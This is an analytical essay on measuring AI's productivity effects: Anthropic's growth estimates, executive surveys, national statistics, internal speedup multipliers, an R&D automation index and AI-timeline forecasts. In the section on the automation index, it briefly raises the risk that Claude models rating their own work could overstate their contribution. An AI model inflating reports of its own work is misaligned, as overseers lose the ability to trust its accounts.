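gain = 0.11 × ln 5 = 0.11 × 1.609 = 0.177

or roughly 17%, as METR puts it. Tamkin and McCrory assume that AI takes ten years to spread through the whole economy. Dividing 0.177 by ten gives 1.8% a year, which would roughly double the growth rate the US had seen since 2019.

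The ten-year adoption period is an assumption, and the annual rate depends heavily on it. The same total gain would add 3.5% a year if adoption took five years and 0.9% if it took twenty. The gain is also one-time, so the extra growth would stop once everyone had adopted AI, unless the models kept improving.

### How reliable the time estimates are

Tamkin and McCrory checked Claude's time estimates in two ways. They reworded the question for 1,800 conversations and found that the answers agreed closely, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. They also had Claude estimate how long 1,000 real software tasks would take, based on their titles and descriptions, and compared its estimates with the times developers had recorded. The rank correlation with recorded time was 0.44 for Claude's estimates and 0.50 for the developers' own. The correlation on a logarithmic scale, which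 also reflects the size of the differences, was clearly lower for Claude, at 0.46 against 0.67.

These checks support using Claude to tell long tasks from short ones, but they only weakly support the 80%. A correlation would be the same if Claude doubled every estimate, and Tamkin and McCrory found that it tends to overestimate. If a task estimated at 90 minutes really takes 45 minutes by hand and 18 minutes with AI, the speedup is 2.5x and the total gain falls from 17.7% to 10.1%. Neither check covered Claude's estimates of the time people spent with AI.

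That time is probably too low, because Claude was asked to include relevant work outside the conversation but could see only the transcript. Someone who spends 18 minutes in the chat and another 27 minutes correcting the result finishes a 90-minute task in 45 minutes, a 2x speedup. If this were typical, the total gain would be 7.6%, less than half the original estimate.

Tamkin and McCrory note that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, and list results of 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and below zero. The table applies these savings to the same 11% of wages.

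| Time saved | Speedup | Total gain | Gain per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.0x | 17.7% | 1.8% |
| 56% | 2.3x | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| 40% | 1.7x | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| 26% | 1.4x | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| 14% | 1.2x | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Many of those trials tested older systems, so the lower rows may be too pessimistic for current ones.

### Which work the speedup applies to

The calculation applies the 5x speedup to all the work in each O*NET category that Claude users touch. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that people probably bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. Substitution within a category, which METR raises and the memo example illustrated earlier, makes this problem worse. If the 5x speedup applies to only a quarter of the old work in each category, the affected share of wages falls from 11% to 2.75%, and the total gain is 4.4%. No one has measured the real fraction, and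 it can't be calculated from Claude's transcripts because they don't include the work people did without Claude.

The estimate also depends heavily on the rule for deciding which tasks count. When Anthropic repeated the analysis in January 2026 with a million conversations, many more rare tasks appeared. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations would have raised the estimate to about 5% a year. Anthropic instead required at least 200 conversations, a threshold it chose because it reproduced the earlier 1.8%, so the second study does not independently confirm the first. The 5% figure is hard to believe, since 15 conversations in a million are poor evidence that AI could speed up a task for everyone who does it, but the 200-conversation threshold has no better justification.

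Some of the omissions make the estimate too low. It covers only conversations in Claude's chat product, holds the models at their 2025 level for ten years, and leaves out any effect of AI on scientific discovery or on how companies organise work. Tamkin and McCrory therefore present the 1.8% as an exercise based on current use, not a prediction. They suggest it could become an approximate lower bound as models improve. This is possible, but models would have to improve a lot first, because the estimate may be several times too high for today's models.

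### Allowing for failures and bottlenecks

In January 2026, Ruth Appel and colleagues at Anthropic revised the estimate and corrected two of these weaknesses. They multiplied each task's gain by Claude's success rate, about two-thirds in the chat product, to allow for failures. This lowered the estimate from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year. The estimate fell to 1.0 for requests sent by other companies' software, which succeeded less often.

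This correction is probably too small. Multiplying the gain by the success rate assumes that people use AI only on the parts of a task where it works, so failures cost them nothing. If they find out about a failure only afterwards, the formula from the section on hours saved applies. For a 90-minute task with 18 minutes of AI use and a two-thirds success rate, it gives

expected time = 18 + 1/3 × 90 = 48 minutes

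That is a speedup of 1.9x, and the gain across the economy is 0.7% a year instead of 1.2%. The true figure depends on how well people can predict what AI will get wrong.

The revision also replaced the assumption that tasks within a job have an elasticity of substitution of 1. The ranges below cover the chat product and software requests.

| Elasticity between tasks in a job | Points a year before allowing for failures | After allowing for failures |
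|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 to 2.6 | Not reported |

At an elasticity of 0.5, failures make little difference because the tasks that AI doesn't speed up already limit the gain. A teacher who plans lessons in minutes still spends the same hours in the classroom. The low end of the table seems more realistic for most jobs, since few people can replace their slow tasks with more of their fast ones. Even this estimate may be too high, because the revision accounts for bottlenecks only within each occupation. If programmers write code faster but the separate staff who test it don't work any faster, the calculation still counts the programmers' full gain.

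### Why Acemoglu's estimate was so much lower

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used the same theorem and found that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists his inputs. AI could affect 20% of US tasks, companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, and each automated task would save 27% of its labour cost. With labour receiving 57% of income in the affected industries, the total is

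0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together. Anthropic's 1.8% is for labour productivity, which rises by more because companies also invest in new equipment. Tamkin and McCrory convert it to total factor productivity by multiplying by labour's share of income, about 0.6, which gives 1.1% a year. The two estimates then differ by a factor of 15.

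| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 4.6% | 11% | 2.4 |
| Gain on each affected task | 0.27 | 1.61 (ln 5) | 6.0 |
| Labour's share of income | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| Total gain over ten years | 0.71% | 10.6% | 15 |

Most of the difference comes from the gain on each task. An 80% saving is three times as large as a 27% saving, and using the logarithm widens the gap further. Acemoglu multiplied by the percentage saved, which is accurate enough at 27%, but at 80% the logarithm gives twice as much. That extra factor of two is justified only if people can shift their work towards the faster tasks.

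Acemoglu's estimate is now mostly of historical interest. His inputs date from before coding agents, and his figure of 4.6% of tasks looks too low because Claude's users alone cover tasks worth 11% of wages. His 27% saving looks more accurate, because trials that time people's whole work have mostly found savings nearer to 27% than to 80%. Combining Anthropic's 11% with Acemoglu's 27% gives a labour productivity gain of about 0.35% a year.

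Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence on each input differently, and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times his figure. Cunningham's list also includes forecasts of 18% and 30% a year, but those come from models in which AI takes over most or all work, a case Hulten's theorem doesn't cover.

### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but People Matters reports that 89% saw no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years and more than 90% saw none on employment. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year.

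The Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix* reports more favourable results from US finance chiefs, who credited AI with an average productivity gain of 1.8% in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026. Both surveys can be right, because the average is 1.8% if nine firms in ten gain nothing and the tenth gains 18%. But the surveys also differ in their samples and questions. Executives rarely measure AI's effect directly, so both sets of answers are partly guesswork.

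The answers Yotzov and colleagues collected are also almost a year old. According to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, they date from between November 2025 and January 2026, before most of this year's models came out.

### What the official statistics show

US output per hour rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Productivity varies a lot from quarter to quarter (Mutikani, *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, 2026), so the 2.1% rise over the full year is more informative.

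Since late 2019, US productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The timing makes it hard to credit AI with the difference. The faster growth began about three years before most people had used a chatbot, and growth over the past year was slightly below the average since late 2019, although far more people were using AI by then.

In the UK, output per hour rose by 2.5% over the same year, as News Anyway's *UK output per hour rises 2.5 per cent year on year* (2026) reports. A fall in hours worked accounts for a fifth of that rise. Productivity is up 8.8% since 2019, or about 1.2% a year, which is no faster than its average since 1997.

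These figures rule out a very large effect. If AI were already adding 1.8 points a year in the US, growth without it would have been only 0.3% over the past year, far below the rate before 2019. An effect of 0.3 or 0.5 points could easily go undetected. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. That revision and one new quarter of data raised the growth rate since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, a change nearly three times Acemoglu's estimate of AI's annual effect.

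The productivity figure will probably go up too, because the US government has since raised its estimate of third-quarter economic growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026). Since these are annualised rates for one quarter, a 0.9-point revision would add only about 0.2 points to growth over the year.

### Adoption lags

The most common explanation for large task savings and small measured effects is that companies take years to use a new technology well. Fortune (2026) compares AI with computers, which the economist Robert Solow said in 1987 could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains from computers came later, with US total factor productivity growing by 1.6% a year from 1995 to 2004, compared with 0.7% from 2015 to 2024. According to Aghion and Bunel, electricity took around 30 years to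 raise productivity.

A lag in adoption can hide a substantial effect. Suppose the gain will eventually be 7%, as in the calculation that allows for failures, and companies have adopted AI for a fifth of the work it will eventually cover. Productivity would then be 1.4% higher than it would have been without AI. Over the three years that executives were asked about, that is less than 0.5% a year, too little to stand out in the national figures.

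Some direct evidence suggests a lag. Most firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had adopted AI, but use was light, at 1.5 hours a week. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and succeeded more often, which fits the idea that people need time to learn. It could also mean that the keenest and most skilled people signed up first.

The comparison with computers shows only that productivity gains can be delayed. Many technologies never noticeably raised national productivity, and in their early years they would have looked the same as computers did.

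### Benefits without a price

Productivity statistics measure output at market prices, so they miss benefits that nobody pays for. If an employee finishes a report two hours early and spends the time resting, paid hours and output stay the same. A person who gets a free answer to a legal question is better off, but measured output may fall if they would otherwise have paid a lawyer. If a product improves but its price doesn't change, the improvement counts only if statisticians adjust for quality.

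Some of the savings in Anthropic's study also fall outside the main US productivity measure. One group of users prepared teaching material in 11 minutes that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours without AI. That measure covers businesses but not government, so it excludes most schoolteachers.

Unpriced benefits can't account for the whole gap, though. Software developers contribute 19% of Anthropic's estimated gain, more than any other occupation, and most of them work for businesses that sell what they make. If those businesses produced much more per hour, the gain should eventually appear in their sales or costs.

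### Telling the explanations apart

If adoption lags are the reason, the gains should appear first in the firms and industries that use AI most. Researchers should measure use by hours or completed work, not by whether a firm has adopted AI, since a firm with a few light users counts as an adopter. They also need to compare changes in productivity rather than levels, because Yotzov and colleagues found that firms that were already more productive used AI more. If productivity at heavy users grew no faster over several years than at similar firms with little use, a lag would no longer be a convincing explanation. The UK's statistics office plans to publish its first industry figures under a new method in March 2027, which will make part of this comparison possible.

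The executives' forecast of a 1.4% gain by about the start of 2029 provides another test. If use rises several-fold by then and nine in ten executives still report no effect, the more likely explanation is that the savings on individual tasks were smaller than estimated from the transcripts.

If AI produced large benefits that sales figures don't include, workers would report shorter or easier days for the same output, and people who use AI for free would demand a substantial payment to give it up for a month. Researchers can measure the first with time diaries and the second with experiments that offer real money. If both effects were small, a large hidden benefit would be unlikely.

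The most direct test is to time a representative sample of whole jobs with and without AI, including time spent checking the AI's output and tasks people would not have chosen to give to AI. If the saving on the affected tasks were nearer 26% than 80%, the expected gain would be about 0.3% a year even with full adoption, and the small effects seen so far would need no further explanation.

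## Checking claims of very large multipliers

National statistics show small effects at most, yet some AI developers report very large gains inside their own companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives figures of 52x, 8x and 4x, along with an engineer's estimate that Claude did four years of work on one set of fixes. Each figure may be accurate, but none of them is the factor by which Anthropic became more productive. Five checks help in judging a claim of 5x, 50x or 1,000x:

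1. Identify what the number counts, such as hours, lines of code, the speed of a program or someone's opinion.
2. Find the baseline, and find out who chose the cases.
3. Work out how much time the claim leaves for everything AI doesn't speed up.
4. Separate out the work that nobody would have done without AI.
5. Look for a matching rise in the output the organisation actually wants.

### What Anthropic's figures count

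The 52x figure is the speedup of a computer program. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026.

Anthropic warns against reading the 52x result as a speedup of real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If someone had already doubled the speed of the starting code, the same final program would count as 26x. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x, so Claude's program runs about 13 times as fast as the researcher's. The effect on research is smaller still. If a 100-hour project includes ten hours of waiting for such a program, a 52x speedup cuts the wait to 12 minutes and the project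 to about 90 hours, an overall speedup of 1.11x.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this 8x almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The baseline is also unclear, because the introduction to the same article gives it as 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose during 2025. If it averaged twice the 2024 level in 2025, eight times the 2024 level is 6.7 times the 2021 to 2025 average.

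Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to convert the 8x into a gain for researchers, using assumptions that others at METR dispute. One reader of his post pointed out that if engineers spend half their time coding, and every line of code needs a fixed amount of other work, they could only double their output of lines even if writing code took no time. An eightfold rise therefore means either that coding used to take at least seven-eighths of their time, or that they now write far more code for each hour of design, discussion and review. The second seems more likely, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. If so, the extra lines are probably worth less than the earlier ones. In the GitHub data described earlier, lines rose 17.3-fold while releases rose only 1.3-fold.

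The 4x figure is based on people's own estimates. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, and the median answer was about 4x. Anthropic asked only about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which is a good baseline because it excludes Cadillac tasks, the ones people take on only because they have AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

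### How much time the claim leaves

If a fixed list of tasks took 40 hours without AI, a 5x speedup means it now takes eight. Even if AI does its part instantly, the tasks it can't help with and the ones people redo by hand after it fails have to fit into those eight hours.

| Claimed speedup | Time left from a 40-hour week | Largest share of the old work that people can still do by hand |
|---|---|---|
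| 4x | 10 hours | 25% |
| 5x | 8 hours | 20% |
| 50x | 48 minutes | 2% |
| 1,000x | 2.4 minutes | 0.1% |

A claim that AI makes someone 1,000 times faster at their whole job is false if the job includes three minutes a week of anything AI can't do. A 5x claim is also false for the example team if AI speeds up only its coding, because Amdahl's law limits the team's overall speedup to 1.67x.

Anthropic's 4x is harder to rule out. In an earlier survey, Anthropic staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. If the other 40% took as long as before, their productivity could have risen to at most 2.5x, so the 1.5x they reported was possible. For 4x to be right in March 2026, AI must have been speeding up work that used to take at least 75% of their time. That is plausible for researchers who mostly write code and run experiments, but much less so for those who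 spend a day and a half a week in meetings.

### Multiplying stages and converting shares

Suppose a research project has three stages of ten days each: writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results. If AI makes every stage ten times faster, the project takes three days instead of 30, which is a 10x speedup. Multiplying 10 × 10 × 10 to claim 1,000x would be a mistake. If AI speeds up only two of the stages, the project takes 12 days, a 2.5x speedup. If it speeds up only one, the project takes 21 days, a 1.43x speedup.

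Multiplying two speedups is correct when both reduce the same hours. If researchers need half as many training runs and each run takes half as long, total running time falls to a quarter, a 4x speedup. Anyone who multiplies several factors should therefore state which hours each one reduces.

The other common mistake is to convert the share of code that AI writes into a multiplier. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Converting 80% into a multiplier of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5x assumes that people still write as many lines as they did before AI. If AI instead replaces four-fifths of the lines people used to write, its share is also 80%, but the total number of lines hasn't changed.

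Anthropic's numbers don't fit the 5x calculation. If total lines per engineer rose eightfold and Claude wrote 80% of them, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times as much code as an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing 60% more by hand. Anthropic says that the remainder includes automatically generated code and that its records miss some of Claude's work, so Claude's true share is probably higher. Some of Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The same faulty conversion would turn a 90% share into 10x, although the company's output is the same whichever share someone quotes.

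The gain in output depends on how much time people spend on the code that AI writes. Suppose AI writes 80% of the example team's changes, and an engineer spends two hours instructing, checking and repairing each one, instead of four hours coding it by hand. Average coding time per change falls to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 hours. With two hours of review and four of other work, a change takes 8.4 hours instead of ten, so the team's output is 1.19x what it was.

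### Work nobody would have done by hand

A programmer on an online forum gave an example that doesn't involve AI. The programmer used to spend 2% of their time writing about 50 test cases a month, so a month of doing nothing else would have produced 2,500. They then started using a property-based testing framework, which generates test cases automatically from a rule that the software should always obey and can produce a million in a month. Writing that many by hand would take 400 months, but the programmer put the productivity gain at about 2%, the share of time that the old tests had taken.

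Without AI, nobody would have spent 400 months on this. The programmer pointed out that someone who needed a million tests would have noticed the repetition and built a crude version of the framework. An estimate of the time without AI should allow for the shortcuts people would have found, but a model that reads a transcript and estimates each piece of work separately will usually leave them out.

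In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of 1,000. The engineer who supervised the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, or about a day and a quarter of working time per fix. Anthropic hasn't said how long the engineer spent. A full month would imply a speedup of 48x, and a week about 200x. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would not otherwise have happened, so they did not save the company four years.

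The factor of 1,000 isn't a productivity multiplier either, and how much the fixes were worth depends on how common the errors were. Customers would notice the improvement if one request in 100 used to fail this way, but probably not if it was one in ten million. As with the example team's dashboard, a better measure is how many weeks of an engineer's time Anthropic would have given up to get the fixes.

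Such work is common enough to distort an average. In the earlier staff survey, 27% of the work Anthropic employees did with Claude was tasks they would not otherwise have done. If those tasks were worthless and made up 27% of the estimated time by hand, a calculated speedup of 5x would fall to 3.65x.

### Why large multipliers are hard to measure

The most reliable way to check a multiplier is to time people doing the work without AI, but the cost rises with the multiplier. A task that takes ten hours with a 50x speedup would take 500 hours without AI. At the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial, those 500 hours would cost $75,000, about as much as the developers' time for all 246 tasks in that trial. Large multipliers therefore almost always depend on a guess about how long the work would take without AI.

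Those guesses can be far off. In an online discussion, a METR researcher said a colleague was over 30 times faster with AI on some days. The colleague had asked GPT-5 how long a person without AI would have needed for each day's tasks. A 30x speedup over an eight-hour day means 240 hours of work, or six working weeks. After another colleague analysed the estimate, the researcher revised it to nearer 10x on the best days, or two working weeks. The researcher thought some of the other staff were at least twice as fast with AI and some might be less.

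Errors in the time spent with AI also matter more for large multipliers. If a job that takes 100 hours without AI takes 50 hours with it, the speedup is 2x, and counting two forgotten hours of checking lowers it only to 1.92x. If the job takes two hours with AI, counting the same two forgotten hours lowers the speedup from 50x to 25x. People can easily forget two hours of reading results, waiting and deciding what to ask for next when that time is spread over a week.

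A speedup measured on an engineer's best day also overstates their usual speedup. If an engineer is 10x as fast on one day a week and 1.5x as fast on the other four, the week's speedup is (10 + 4 × 1.5)/5 = 3.2x. The choice of cases affects comparisons of judgment too. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and had Claude suggest a next step from the same point. A second Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic reports both results and uses the first mainly to compare models with each other, which is reasonable. A reader who saw only the 64% could conclude that Claude has better judgment than the researchers.

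### What staff surveys can establish

The gains reported by Anthropic's employees have risen quickly. For Claude Opus 4.6, they reported gains of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. These are multipliers of 1.3x to 8x, with a median of 2x and a mean of 2.5x. Misreading "100% more" as "1x" would imply no gain. The median for Mythos Preview was 4x, which some forecasters have since used in their work, and the average for an unreleased model in October was about 12x.

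METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how much survey design can matter. It concerns a different survey, in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought it 45% likely gave the same answer as someone who thought it nearly impossible. Anthropic asked the five people who first chose a higher answer to clarify, but did not follow up with those whose answers implied a low risk. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold.

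In its original review, METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of outside evidence such as its own evaluations.

Most of these flaws would make a model look less capable, so they are no reason to think the 4x figure is too high. METR's more general concern, that people misjudge how AI affects their own work, applies to both surveys.

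### Anthropic's automation index

METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing researchers, for example if it ran every experiment while people chose the direction. A measure of how much of the work AI does would help detect this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed one, the R&D Automation Index, which rates research and engineering work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop).

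According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to Slack messages and other internal records. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5.

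Claude models did the rating, so a model that overestimates its own contribution could raise the score. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and plans to let independent evaluators check the index. Written records such as Slack messages may also miss people's thinking and spoken conversations.

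Even a perfectly accurate index wouldn't be enough to calculate a speedup, because it doesn't measure how much time people still spend on work at each level. Suppose the index weights work by the time it would take without AI, and that 26% of the work is at AL4, 64% at AL3 and 10% below AL3. Suppose also that people spend a tenth of the original time on the AL4 work and all of the original time on the work below AL3. If AL3 work takes half the original time, the total is 0.026 + 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.446 of what it was, a speedup of 2.2x. If AL3 work takes 80% of the original time, the speedup is 1.6x. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies also record how researchers divide their time, which would supply the missing data on time spent at each level.

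Mint also reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. This is not the same as having 30,000 extra researchers, because some agents may be repeating each other's work or waiting for a program to finish, and the agents' output helps only if people can use it.

### From 12x per person to 2x for the company

Anthropic most wants better models from its researchers, so the last check is whether its models are improving faster. Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained 2x acceleration that it could attribute to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came closer to 2x after an 11-week investigation with access to unreleased models.

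METR estimated that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the figure was 1.9x, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.8x the earlier pace. A sustained 2x from AI is therefore possible but not established.

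This estimate may be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell by exactly how much.

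The gap between 1.8x for the company and 12x for its employees is large. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the 12x figure was double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. METR noted that employees had answered with little effort, and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

The 12x and 1.8x figures could both be right. If a 1% rise in what researchers produce raises the pace of progress by 0.24% (an elasticity of 0.24), a 12-fold rise gives 12^0.24 = 1.8x. An effect that weak is possible if computing power for experiments is the main limit. There may also be a delay, because the models finished in October came partly from research done months earlier with weaker tools. But the employees may have overestimated how much more they produced. If each researcher produced three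 times as much, an elasticity of 0.54 would give the same 1.8x. Without an independent measurement of either researchers' output or the elasticity, the company's progress can't confirm the 12x.

### Where large gains are real

Large speedups can still be real. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the cause and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days, which is a speedup of 8x to 12x assuming eight-hour days. The baseline is still an estimate, but someone clearly wanted the work done, and it was easy to tell whether the fix had worked.

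Large gains can also occur in research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well can a weaker model supervise a stronger one? Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. At $150 an hour, the researchers' two person-weeks of labour would cost $12,000, so the agents achieved about four times as much for one and a half times the money. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. The experiment is therefore evidence of a large gain on a problem that a computer can score, but much weaker evidence about research in general.

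Large gains are most believable when AI can do nearly the whole task, a person can check the result quickly, and someone would have paid for the work anyway. Some people's jobs consist mostly of such tasks. If AI makes 38 of a freelancer's 40 weekly hours ten times faster, the same work takes 5.8 hours, a speedup of 6.9x. The freelancer's income will rise by that much only if clients want nearly seven times as much work at the same price.

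A multiplier is the wrong measure for people who couldn't have done a task without AI. A shop owner who can't program might build a booking system with an AI agent in an afternoon. Without AI, the owner would first have had to spend months learning to program, so the calculated speedup could easily be several hundredfold. But the owner would more likely have hired a programmer or kept using a paper diary. If a programmer would have charged $3,000 and the owner would have paid it, AI saved $3,000 minus the cost of the afternoon. If the owner would have kept the diary, the gain is how much more the booking system is worth than the diary, which may be much less.

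## Forecasting output from capability trends

A forecast of output needs a trend in what AI can do and a rule for converting that trend into finished work. Forecasters mostly extend trends in time horizons or measured uplift. They can also use experiments that relate people's speed to the effective compute of the model they use.

### Extending the trend in time horizons

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the time until it reaches a chosen threshold is

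months = *d* × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

Choosing the threshold is the difficult part. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon this requires from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

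The table starts from an 80% horizon of four hours, roughly the figure Naam gave for Mythos Preview in the spring, and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 49 | 58 |
| 4.5 months | 40 | 47 |
| 4 months | 36 | 42 |

Tripling the threshold adds only six to nine months, while cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 saves more than a year.

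Thirty-six months from April 2026 is spring 2029, later than Kokotajlo's median. Part of the gap probably comes from assuming that later doublings take less time than earlier ones. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, the one-year horizon arrives after about 24 months instead of 36. The horizon would become infinite at 40 months, passing every threshold before then. Forecasters disagree strongly about how much the doublings will shorten, and they can't settle it with the data so far.

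To get from a date for the Automated Coder to an estimate of output, a forecaster still has to convert the future horizon into success rates on real tasks, and then into hours saved.

### Extending the trend in uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which all three authors belong, switched to a different main method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extend the trend in coding uplift, meaning the speedup that AI gives software engineers at the leading AI companies. They assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a fixed interval. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves only the part that comes from AI. If uplift is *U*₀ today,

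uplift after *t* months = 1 + (*U*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

months to reach uplift *U* = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2x today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that the Automated Coder milestone arrives at an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the milestone in May 2028.

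| Uplift today | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Months to 20x | Months to 32x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 5 months | 33 | 36 |
| 2x | 5 months | 21 | 25 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 9 | 12 |

The result here depends little on the threshold but heavily on the starting value chosen for today's uplift. The low value, 1.2x, is the top of the range the group takes from METR's second trial, which probably understated the effect. The 4x value is the figure Anthropic's research staff reported for Mythos Preview.

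The 20x is an estimate of how much faster engineers would be coding with AI by the time their company would rather lose the engineers than the AI. The estimate from the group's full model is 32x. Kokotajlo uses the lower figure because the full model doesn't account for AI being less efficient than people at completing coding tasks.

One reader of the post questioned whether any level of uplift can mark this milestone. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly but can't do the other 5%. Engineers with AI are then 20 times as fast as engineers without it, but AI alone finishes nothing, so no company would choose AI over its engineers. The 20x threshold works only if AI can also do the last part of the job by the time uplift reaches 20x.

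The group prefers uplift to time horizons for two reasons. First, it is less uncertain about what uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder than about what horizon does, and it doubts that any finite horizon would be enough. Second, it expects uplift minus 1 to grow at a steadier rate as effective compute rises, so the forecast depends less on guessing how much the trend will bend upwards. The group concedes that time horizons are easier to measure.

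### How far the uplift forecast rests on staff surveys

The doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's surveys of its employees, who reported a 1.25x uplift with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and 4x with Mythos Preview about seven months later. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, a 12-fold increase, which means it doubled about every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its release date, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, suspect that the true growth is slower.

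The two survey results are not closely comparable. The 1.25x is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, while the 4x is an average over a broader group of research staff.

The group argues that employees who exaggerate would not distort the doubling time much unless they exaggerated more over time. That is true only if they inflate uplift minus 1 by a constant factor. If they inflate uplift itself by 20% each time, the true values are 1.04x and 3.3x, and the doubling time falls from 2 months to 1.2 months. If they inflate it by 49%, as developers did in METR's first trial, the true values are 0.84x and 2.7x, and uplift minus 1 has no doubling time because it starts below zero. The trend is very sensitive to small errors in its first point because that point is so close to 1x.

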